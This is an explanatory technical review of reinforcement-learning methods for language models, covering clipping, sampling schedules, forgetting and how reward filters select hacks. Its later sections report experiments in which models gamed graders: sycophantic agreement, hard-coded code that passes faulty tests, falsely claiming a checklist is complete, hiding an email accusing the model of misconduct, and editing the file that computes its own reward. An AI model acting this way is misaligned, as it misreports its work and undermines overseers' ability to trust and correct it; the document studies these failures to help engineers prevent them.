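ScaleRL uses importance ratios but no value network or KL penalty, and its largest run stayed stable for 100,000 GPU-hours. This is good evidence that the KL penalty is optional when an automatic checker gives the reward, but it does not settle whether to drop the penalty when a learned model does. The study did not test a value network, so it shows only that a large run can stay stable without one.

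Zhang and colleagues take a different view of the KL penalty and keep it in corrected form. Their method, regularized policy gradient (RPG), combines it with REINFORCE, dual clipping and a reference model that they periodically replace with the current one. They trained small Qwen models on about 13,900 mathematics problems. With an 8,000-token context, the accuracy after 400 steps was as follows, in per cent:

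| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 | 91.1 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 44.7 | 93.8 |
| RPG, penalising KL from the old model to the new | 59.1 | 48.3 | 94.5 |
| RPG, penalising KL from the new model to the old | 57.1 | 50.7 | 94.0 |

The comparison with DAPO is fairer because RPG uses DAPO's wider upper clipping limit and prompt selection method. The remaining gain of about three to six points on AIME could come from the corrected penalty, the moving reference or the form of the loss. A penalty for moving away from a recent model restrains training much less than one for moving away from the starting model, so these results don't conflict with dropping the usual penalty.

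### Clipping under random rewards

Clipping can also change what a model learns, even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Without clipping, random rewards give no direction on average. After subtracting the group's mean, a completion's weight is as likely to be positive as negative, and the two cases cancel. With clipping they cancel only while the ratio stays within the limits:

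| Ratio | Multiplier if the weight is +1 | Multiplier if the weight is −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −1.3 | −0.65 |

On average, clipping pulls a token back towards its old probability once it has moved too far in either direction. With a clip range of 0.2, clipping can pull a token with an old probability of 0.9 up if it falls below 0.72, but can never pull it down, because its probability would first have to exceed 1.08. Clipping can pull a token with an old probability of 0.01 in either direction. Over many updates, this asymmetry favours whatever the model already does most often. The effect occurs only if there is more than one update per batch or something else moves the ratios away from 1.

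Even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues found that its answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 per cent when they did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to about 90 per cent or more, even with uninformative rewards. A later version of *Spurious Rewards*, published in 2026, attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping that strengthens existing behaviours such as this one.

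The result did not extend to most other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under uninformative rewards. Even for Qwen, the gains were smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems were released after the model's training data was collected. On that test, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Memorisation may explain part of the difference. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens, but argues that on MATH-500 those tokens form answers the model has already seen. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces the gains to memorised answers and identifies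 the layers involved. But it counts any question the model gets right only after training as leaked, which would include questions the model had learned to solve.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about clipping. They found that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy and makes the model more confident, but that lower entropy alone does not improve accuracy. They also report that gains extend beyond contaminated benchmarks, so memorisation alone cannot explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the choice of training prompts matters too. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained on mathematics problems, but when trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

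*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews these explanations and considers the question open, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. A useful experiment would repeat a random-reward run with one update per batch and matching probabilities in both programs, so clipping could have no effect. If accuracy still rose, clipping could not be the cause.

A rise in accuracy does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. An engineer can check this by repeating a short version of the run with coin-flip rewards and testing both models on problems written after the base model's training data was collected. If both models improve by similar amounts, the grader is probably contributing little.

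## Choosing between a fixed dataset, repeated rounds and online sampling

The methods described so far don't specify how often to sample new completions from the model. A team can sample once, filter the results and train on the stored set. It can also repeat this for a few rounds, as in expert iteration, or draw new samples for every update, which engineers call online training. The team can choose the schedule separately from the loss. Cross-entropy on accepted completions works with any of these schedules, and so do losses that also use failures, although those losses need the ratios and clipping described above when the samples are old.

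### What each schedule takes to run

| | One filtered dataset | A few rounds | New samples at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One pass over the prompts | One pass per round | One batch per update |
| Engineering | Two separate jobs | The same two jobs in a loop | A sampler and a trainer that constantly exchange data and parameters |
| Damage to other skills, in the tests below | Often severe | Little or none | Little or none |
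| Reading the data before training | Possible for all of it | Possible, with a pause in each round | Possible only for automatic checks |

Online training can need fewer samples than repeated rounds. With 10,000 prompts and 16 completions each, one dataset takes 160,000 completions and four rounds take 640,000. An online run of 1,000 steps with 512 completions per step takes 512,000. The methods differ more in how flexibly they let a team use its hardware. A team can build a stored dataset on whatever processors are free and reuse it to try several learning rates, but an online run has to sample again for each one.

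With a stored dataset, people also have time to read and search the examples, and delete some, before training. In an online run, software can check every batch, but a person reading the logs mostly sees completions the model has already trained on.

### Expert iteration and PPO on school mathematics

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama 2 models, which are now very old. In each round of expert iteration, the current model answered every question 96 times. The software removed wrong and duplicate solutions, then trained the original pretrained model on the rest. The supervised arm therefore used the model's own filtered outputs. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of word problems:

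| Test and starting point | Model size | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on supplied solutions | 7B | 48 | 44 |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on supplied solutions | 13B | 53 | 51 |
| GSM8K, no supplied solutions | 7B | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, no supplied solutions | 13B | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, no supplied solutions | 7B | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, no supplied solutions | 13B | 69 | 51 |

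With supplied solutions, expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds. PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 completions, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory use required smaller batches. In the runs without supplied solutions, Havrilla and colleagues also tried four samples per question instead of 96. Expert iteration then took more rounds but needed no more samples than PPO on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by only a few percentage points.

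PPO's lower scores do not show that repeated rounds are better than online sampling, because the two methods differed in more than how fresh their samples were. PPO started from the fine-tuned model, trained only a small set of added parameters and used a KL penalty. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that the methods scored similarly because neither explored much beyond what the pretrained model could already do. Without supplied solutions, the 13B model solved 83 per cent of GSM8K problems within 96 attempts after either method. If a model's samples barely change during training, drawing new ones more often adds little. The *DeepSeekMath* test described earlier showed the same pattern in its early stages.

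### Forgetting depends on where the data came from

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning, trying dozens of settings for each. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO left the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

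However, the supervised arm trained on correct solutions from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, rather than on the Qwen model's own filtered outputs. GRPO trained on the Qwen model's own samples, so the two arms differed in data source as well as loss. Many comparisons of supervised and reinforcement training have this confound, so a difference between their arms can't be attributed to the loss.

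In the example with three completions, changing only the source of the training data more than doubles the KL divergence from the starting model. As calculated earlier, a model that learns the accepted part of its own distribution ends up with a divergence of 1.6 nats. If the data instead comes from another model that always writes B, training with the same cross-entropy loss produces a model that passes just as often, but its divergence is log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats.

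In a further test on the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of fresh samples and negative weights. They compared GRPO with 1–0 REINFORCE, which samples from the current model and takes a supervised step on the correct answers only. They also ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which trains on stored pairs of correct and incorrect answers from other models. 1–0 REINFORCE kept old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the difference in retention came from sampling from the current model rather than from negative weights.

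Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers to the new task's prompts from the starting model's answers, measured by KL divergence. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71 per cent for the language models. In the classifier's task, many sets of labels were equally correct, so they could work out which correct labels were closest to what the starting model would give. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

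### One round of the model's own outputs is not enough

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran the comparison that matters most for filtered fine-tuning. One supervised arm used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Another sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, once, and kept the correct ones. Both trained for two epochs. The table shows how many points the models lost on average on tasks outside their training, where a negative number means they improved:

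| Model and training task | Larger model's answers | Own answers, sampled once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

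In three of the six rows, the model forgot less when trained on its own answers than when trained on the larger model's answers, and in the other three it forgot more. Training on the model's own outputs therefore doesn't reliably protect against forgetting if the run samples them only once.

Chen and colleagues then kept the supervised loss and the filter but sampled new answers at the start of every epoch. On instruction following and general knowledge, Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters matched or beat the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with mild or no forgetting. This is the best evidence here that sampling new answers matters separately from the loss, although it covers only one model family and the resampled runs also trained for more epochs.

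Much of the difference probably arises because training on a small stored set keeps pushing the model towards a few exact texts, whereas the average update on fresh samples shrinks to zero as the pass rate approaches 1. If the model instead learned the accepted part of its original distribution exactly, it would stay as close to its start as any model that always passes. A smaller learning rate also reduced forgetting in the single-sample runs, but those models were less accurate on the new task, even with more epochs.

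Other parts of GRPO do less to explain why it forgets little. Removing its KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE without a baseline also forgot little, but it learned less. On arithmetic, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. Fresh sampling protects old skills, but the choice of weights can still greatly affect how much the model learns.

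Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52. When Llama 1B was trained on general knowledge, using its own answers caused less divergence than using the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting. A rising KL divergence is a useful warning, but engineers still need to test the old skills directly.

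### Why new samples can help when the objectives look equivalent

A team can train a model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked, or it can first train a reward model on those pairs and use it to grade new samples during online training. The new samples add no information about what people prefer, so it is puzzling why online training would help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proves that both routes lead to the same policy if the optimisation is perfect and the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.

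In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both arms used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The offline arm used stored human rankings rather than the model's own filtered outputs. In the other arm, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the same rankings picked the best and the worst.

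With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human references 49.7 per cent of the time after offline training and 56.1 per cent after training with new samples. A second epoch on the stored rankings raised the offline result to only 52.2 per cent. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 54.9 per cent with offline training and 60.8 per cent with new samples.

The loss was the same, so it cannot explain the gap. But the experiment provides little evidence about sampling at every step, because *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses "online" for training on one batch of new samples, which is a single round as defined here.

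Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so a reward model can learn a good rule from limited data and apply it to new samples. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They predicted that the gain from new samples would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. On two-word summaries, new samples raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

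The result of the word-overlap test has another possible explanation, because the test's stored pairs already came from the model in training. Swamy and colleagues report that the gap remained after other changes to the source of the samples, which makes that explanation less likely. In practice, a new round is most useful when the grader can judge answers the stored data do not cover.

### A fixed dataset moved closer to the model

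If the model almost never passes, sampling more often does not help, and the team needs solutions from elsewhere. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, show that such solutions do less damage if one first rewrites them in the model's own style:

1. Start from an expert's solution and show it to the base model.
2. Have the model rewrite the answer from a randomly chosen position onwards.
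3. Accept or reject the rewrite by a rule that favours text the base model would find probable without seeing the expert's solution.
4. Repeat, extending the answer one block at a time.

With enough repetitions, and if every rewrite stays correct, the answers follow the accepted part of the base model's distribution. Filtering would give the same distribution but could take an impractical number of samples. The supervised arms used someone else's solutions, from GPT-5 for chemistry and from an existing dataset for mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average over earlier skills in brackets:

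| Training | Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 (59.7) | 31.5 (42.2) |
| Expert solutions | 61.8 (52.0) | 24.3 (38.9) |
| Rewritten expert solutions | 66.0 (58.6) | 49.5 (42.0) |
| GRPO | not tested | 45.7 (41.4) |

The second and third rows use the same supervised loss, so the change in data must explain the gain. The comparison with GRPO is weaker, because Karan and colleagues tuned the supervised runs but used default settings for GRPO. On medical questions, a single plain rewrite of the solutions gave almost no gain over the originals (45.8 against 45.7 per cent), and the average score on earlier skills still fell from 59.7 to 51.6. A dataset rewritten for a different model also did badly, so a team would have to redo the rewriting for each base model.

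Karan and colleagues estimate that the rewriting uses N T² / (4B) tokens for an answer of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N repetitions per block. Their settings of N = 10, T = 1,856 and B = 32 give about 269,000 tokens per problem, the equivalent of 145 full-length completions. A team does this rewriting once, before training, and can read the finished dataset.

### Reinforcement learning as a repair

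In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran PPO after supervised fine-tuning instead of comparing the two as alternatives. The supervised stage used a labelled dataset, not the model's own filtered outputs. The task was to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24, and they tested whether the skill carried over by changing the rule for the value of face cards.

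Llama-3.2-11B reached 17.5 per cent under the changed rule early in supervised training, then fell to 9.0 with further training. PPO raised it to 15.4, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 19.7 to 17.1, and PPO recovered all of the loss. After too much supervised training, PPO could no longer recover the lost performance.

On this kind of generalisation, neither model did better after PPO than at its early supervised checkpoint, so stopping earlier would have worked at least as well. However, the early checkpoints were less accurate under the original rule. Jin and colleagues did not try filtered fine-tuning in place of PPO, so the recovery may come from training on the model's own fresh samples rather than from PPO's loss.

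### A rule for choosing

One round is enough when the model already passes a fair share of the prompts and the aim is limited, such as teaching an answer format or preparing a model for later reinforcement learning. It also suits cases where people must approve the data before training. As with any filtered dataset, the team should stop training early and test skills outside the task. If the model passes almost no prompts, the team needs expert solutions, preferably rewritten to resemble the model's own outputs.

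A few rounds are a good default when larger gains are needed. Another round is worthwhile if the new model passes held-out prompts that the old one failed, or if the last round damaged other skills before the pass rate levelled off. In the second case, the next attempt should take fewer steps on each set of samples.

Online sampling makes sense when samples go stale faster than the team can run rounds. A short experiment can test this by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one on stored samples and one on fresh samples, with the same loss, prompts, learning rate and number of updates. If the fresh copy is clearly better on held-out prompts and on skills the model already had, the extra engineering is probably justified, provided the team trusts its grader enough to train on completions that nobody has read.

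## How a filter selects reward hacks, with numbers

The filter selects completions only by reward, so a team that trains on completions it hasn't read depends entirely on its grader. If a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward, both enter the dataset. The model is then trained to imitate both equally, because the supervised loss contains no other information about what the designer wanted.

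The three-completion example shows how much hacking this can produce. From here on, A (probability 0.18) is a correct program, B (0.02) is a hack that also passes the tests, and C (0.80) fails them.

### One round multiplies hacks and correct answers equally

Full training on the accepted completions raises the probability of A, the correct answer, from 0.18 to 0.90 and that of B, the hack, from 0.02 to 0.10, so the ratio between them is still 9 to 1. *TailSFT* (2026) treats this as an advantage of filtering, because the trained model keeps the starting model's relative preferences among rewarded responses. If some of those responses are hacks, they also keep the same share of the rewarded responses.

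An engineer who measured only real correctness would see a large improvement here. However, the earlier guarantee that fitting the accepted samples raises the pass rate applies only to success as the filter defines it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a formula for how much a proxy filter raises real success compared with an ideal filter. The gain depends on how sharply the proxy separates the model's possible outputs and how well it correlates with real success. In this example, the proxy filter raises real success by 72 points and an ideal filter would raise it by 82, so the hack removes about an eighth of the possible gain.

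### Prompts the model cannot solve

If a prompt has a correct rate c and a hack rate h, hacks make up h / (c + h) of its accepted samples. With h fixed at 2 per cent, the share depends heavily on how often the model can solve the prompt:

| Correct answers | Hacks | Hacks among accepted samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 18% | 2% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 95% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

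In the last row, every example in the dataset is a hack, and full training produces a model that always hacks on that prompt. The grader and the starting hack rate are the same as on the easy prompt.

Drawing more samples doesn't change these shares. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about coding benchmarks, where a model can retry until its program passes the tests. They checked passing programs against a much larger set of hidden tests and found that weaker models had more wrong programs among their passes. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. They warn that datasets built by rejection sampling have the same problem.

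Drawing more samples changes which prompts enter the dataset, because a prompt needs at least one pass. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing answer. Human experts re-examined answers the checker had accepted and judged 28 per cent wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35 per cent on those that needed three or four, and 49 per cent on those that needed five to eight. Many of these were probably lucky guesses with faulty reasoning rather than hacks, but the filter keeps both. Two language models used as judges gave much lower rates for the same kind of answers, at most 24 per cent in the hardest group.

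A model may also hack more often when it is stuck, in which case the table understates the problem on hard prompts. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini, which could also edit the tests. They noticed that it sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. After they kept only the solutions that passed, about 1.2 per cent of the dataset was hacks.

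### The same example under a policy gradient

A policy gradient uses the same reward, so it also reinforces the hack, but in this example it doesn't keep the ratio fixed. As calculated earlier, the logit of A rises nine times as fast as that of B. With very small steps, the gap between them grows at this rate:

rate of change of log(π(A) / π(B)) = (π(A) − π(B)) × (1 − pass rate)

This is a special case of a theorem by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Whichever of two equally rewarded outputs is more common pulls ahead, and its lead makes it pull ahead further. Following the gradient from the starting probabilities gives:

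| Pass rate | Correct answers | Hacks | Hacks among accepted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 47% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 88% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The policy gradient therefore ends with far fewer hacks than full training on the filtered set. Swapping the starting probabilities reverses the result, so policy gradients are not safer in general. If the hack starts at 18 per cent and the correct answer at 2 per cent, the policy gradient produces 98 per cent hacks by the time the pass rate reaches 99 per cent, while full training on the filtered set produces 90 per cent. On a prompt with no correct completions, both methods end up producing only hacks.

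Several papers extend this result within the same kind of model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty eventually settle on a single output, given a small enough learning rate. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran GRPO on a model with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability during training. The correct output that was most likely at the start took over, and when all three started out equally likely, chance determined which one did. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar bias for training with a KL penalty.

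However, these results depend on giving each output its own logit. Suppose instead that one parameter sets the pass rate and another sets the share of hacks among passing outputs. The second parameter has no effect on the average reward, so its average gradient is zero, and the policy gradient keeps the ratio at 9 to 1, as the filter does. Neither version describes a language model well, because its completions share billions of parameters. We therefore can't use the calculation to predict whether a policy gradient will increase or reduce the share of hacks in a real run.

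### When the hack scores highest

So far the hack and the correct answer have earned equal rewards. With a graded score, the hack can earn more. For example, if the grader adds a bonus for speed, a program that looks up three stored answers may score higher than one that sorts the list.

Suppose the run samples four completions per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. The hack now wins whenever it appears at all. If the current hack rate is h, the chance that none of the four samples is a hack is (1 − h)⁴. With full training each round, this becomes the model's new chance of not hacking:

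1 − h_new = (1 − h)⁴

Each round raises the chance of not hacking to the fourth power. Starting from 0.98, it is 0.98⁴ after one round and (0.98⁴)⁴ = 0.98¹⁶ after two, so after t rounds

hack rate = 1 − 0.98^(4^t)

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule behind this formula, that best-of-n repeated M times is the same as a single best-of-n^M from the original model. The correct answer wins when no sample is a hack and at least one is correct, so its rate is 0.98^(4^t) − 0.80^(4^t).

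| Round | Equivalent samples from the original model | Hacks | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| 2 | 16 | 28% | 70% | 3% |
| 3 | 64 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 256 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Real correctness rises for two rounds and then collapses, while the average score improves throughout. A team that stopped checking correctness after the second round would have good reason to think the method worked. Russo finds the same rise and fall in an example with 100 levers, one reliably good and the rest erratic. Raising the score needed to count as a success at first helps pick out the good lever. Beyond a certain point, raising it further selects erratic levers that occasionally score very high, and the average true reward falls below its starting level.

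The result depends on the order of the scores. If A and B tie and the software breaks ties at random, the hack rate never exceeds 10 per cent. If the hack scores slightly below the correct answer but above a failure, the filter selects it only when no sample is correct. Its rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent in the first round, falls to 1 per cent in the second, and is close to zero by the third. On prompts where the model finds no correct answers, a hack that scores slightly above a failure still takes over at the rate in the table.

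### Averaging within prompts brings in more hacks

The choice between pooling accepted samples and averaging them within each prompt affects the share of hacks in the training signal, as well as the emphasis on hard prompts discussed earlier. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts 50 per cent of samples are correct, on hard prompts none are, and on both 2 per cent are hacks.

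The grader accepts 52 of every 100 samples from an easy prompt and 2 of every 100 from a hard one. Two of the accepted samples from each prompt are hacks, so hacks make up 4 of the 54 samples in a pooled dataset, or 7 per cent. If every prompt has equal total weight instead, hacks make up 4 per cent of the weight on easy prompts and all of the weight on hard ones, which averages to 52 per cent.

The figure of 52 per cent requires enough samples for every hard prompt to have at least one pass. With fewer samples, many hard prompts drop out:

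| Samples per prompt | Hard prompts with a pass | Hacks, pooled | Hacks, equal weight per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| 16 | 28% | 7% | 25% |
| 64 | 73% | 7% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 7% | 52% |

Drawing more samples therefore makes the equally weighted dataset worse. A cap on rows per prompt has a similar effect. With 16 samples and no duplicates, the cap of four rows in the earlier `build_round` function gives 11 per cent hacks, and a cap of one gives 25 per cent.

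A low share of hacks in the dataset can also be misleading. A model that fits each prompt's accepted samples exactly will hack in 4 per cent of its answers to easy prompts and all of its answers to hard ones, whichever weighting the run uses. If every hard prompt has at least one accepted sample, a pooled dataset with 7 per cent hacks can therefore produce a model that hacks 52 per cent of the time on the same prompts. The weighting affects how quickly the model reaches that rate, and probably also what it does on new prompts.

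Removing duplicates can raise or lower the share of hacks. In the three-completion example, it raises the hack's share from 10 to 50 per cent. In real code, hacks may be shorter and more alike than correct programs, in which case removing exact copies would discard more hacks than correct programs.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a language model generalises between prompts. Training on correct solutions to easy prompts may teach the model to solve hard ones, so that hacks are no longer the only responses to hard prompts that pass the filter. Training on hacks from hard prompts may also lead the model to hack easy prompts that it used to answer correctly. We can't tell from these calculations which effect is larger.

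Real runs also stop before the model fits the data. In the earlier table, most completions already passed after ten steps, while B was still at 4 per cent. Stopping there would have avoided most of the increase in hacking and given up little of the gain in passes. But if a prompt's only accepted samples are hacks, even the first step pushes the model towards hacking.

With few samples per prompt, the share of hacks among them depends partly on chance. At a hack rate of 2 per cent, 72 per cent of groups of 16 samples contain no hack. If the run accepts four samples for a prompt like the one in the example, there is a 66 per cent chance that all four are correct. One hack among the four makes the target for that prompt 25 per cent hacks. The average is still 10 per cent, but two runs with the same settings can differ on any particular prompt. *TailSFT* notes that standard fine-tuning can overwrite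 the starting model's preferences by fitting the frequencies of a small sample.

### What does protect against selecting hacks

The most direct protection is a grader that rejects the hack. If the hack gets zero reward, it never enters the filtered dataset, so the ratio of correct answers to hacks no longer matters. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from their dataset before fine-tuning, and hacking stayed near zero in the reinforcement learning that followed.

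A partial improvement in the grader helps less on hard prompts than one might expect. Suppose a new check catches nine hacks in ten. In the set of easy and hard prompts, the share of hacks in the pooled dataset falls from 7 to 0.8 per cent. With equal weight per prompt and unlimited samples, it falls only from 52 to 50 per cent, because the few hacks that pass the check are still the only accepted samples on the hard prompts. With 16 samples per prompt instead of unlimited samples, it falls from 25 to 3 per cent, because most hard prompts then have no accepted samples and drop out. Discarding prompts with very low pass rates would help for the same reason, but it would also remove the rare correct solutions among them.

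Filtering with better tests can also produce a more accurate model. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 programs that the model had written. Single-attempt accuracy fell with every set, but it fell less when the programs had passed stricter tests than when they had failed them.

The filter also can't select a hack that the model never samples, because multiplying a probability of zero by any reward gives zero. But a hack with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear about 16 times in a run that draws 160,000 samples, even though someone who reads 100 completions will probably not see it.

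When the hack scores highest, running only a few rounds limits the damage. Under best-of-4 with full training, a hack that starts at one in 10,000 reaches 2.5 per cent after four rounds, 34 per cent after six and 81 per cent after seven, so a run that looked clean for its first few rounds can change quickly. With a pass-or-fail grader, the number of full rounds matters much less, because the first one takes the hack to its final share.

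## Experiments in which supervised training produced reward hacking

We cannot predict from the selection arithmetic whether a model that learns to hack some tasks will also hack tasks it has never seen. Several research teams have tested this by training models on completions from hackable tasks and counting hacks on other tasks. The training data contained hacks in most of these experiments, but in two it contained none and hacking still increased. Those two experiments matter most to a team that trusts its filter, because a perfect filter would not have changed their data.

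### Expert iteration on tasks where hacking pays

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. They built eight sets of short tasks in which a hack scored higher than an honest answer, and trained the model on four of them. The model could earn the reward by agreeing with a user's opinion, agreeing with a user's factual mistake, telling people what they already believed about an event, or picking the answer that the grader had said would earn the most points.

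The four held-out sets allowed for more serious hacks. In one, the model chose between a correct function that failed a faulty test and a series of if-else statements that passed all three tests. In another, the model worked as an email assistant and could hide a message that accused it of misconduct.

Each round fine-tuned the model on 400 answers, the best of five for each of 100 prompts from each training set. After 15 rounds, the model hacked 2.6 times as often as before on the held-out sets, on average. The hacking rate rose by 19 percentage points on the set about choosing code but by only one point on the email assistant set.

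The model reasoned before each answer in a scratchpad that the grader did not see. By the end of training, it wrote more often about what its conversation partner believed and how someone would evaluate its answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the kinds of reasoning that lead to hacks in many tasks, and that this reasoning carried over to new tasks.

The figure of 2.6 compares the trained model with its starting point, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself. In a companion experiment, the researchers used answers written by GPT-4, some hacks and some honest. Training on the hacks, or putting them in the prompt as examples, raised hacking on held-out sets to between 1.3 and 2.0 times the best baseline. But the honest answers also raised hacking in most settings. The researchers offer two possible reasons: fine-tuning on almost anything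 can weaken a model's safeguards, and practice may have helped the model understand the questions.

A smaller experiment in the same work has a better control. The researchers sampled GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers to opinion questions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 that agreed with the user. They trained another copy on 500 unfiltered answers to the same questions. The copy trained on filtered answers hacked more on every set except code selection and the email assistant, the two that least resembled the training questions. Since both copies trained on the model's own outputs, the filter is the most likely cause of the difference.

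All these results come from easy tasks in which 50 to 100 per cent of the prompts were hackable. A real training set would normally have a far smaller share.

### A curriculum of increasingly serious hacks

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a sequence of hackable tasks that began with flattery. Some of the trained models then edited the code that computed their own reward, although no training task had involved this. The original model had been trained only to be helpful, not to be honest or harmless.

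McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the expert-iteration version on gpt-4o-mini, whose developer had trained it to be honest and harmless as well. They used five tasks:

1. The model answers a philosophical question from a user who has just stated a view on it, and earns the reward by agreeing.
2. It rates a user's poor poetry, and has to give at least 3 out of 5.
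3. It reports whether a checklist for an expensive experiment is complete. It is not, but the model earns the reward by claiming that it is. A note in the file warns that the user will check.
4. The checklist task returns without the note.
5. The user asks how many training episodes have taken place. No file contains the answer, but the model can find and edit the file that computes its reward.

The researchers used the fifth task only for testing. For each of the other tasks, they sampled completions from the latest model, kept those above a reward threshold, fine-tuned the model on them and moved to the next task. By design, honest work could not reach the threshold, so every completion they kept was a hack.

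In one arm the model had a single attempt at each prompt. In the other it had up to five attempts in the same context. After each failure it saw its reward, and the software asked it to reflect on how to do better. The attempt that reached the threshold went into the dataset. Both arms had the same budget of generated tokens. The table shows how many training examples each of the three runs collected, with a dash where a run had already stopped:

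| Training task | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical agreement | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Flattering poetry ratings | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist with a warning | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Checklist without a warning | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

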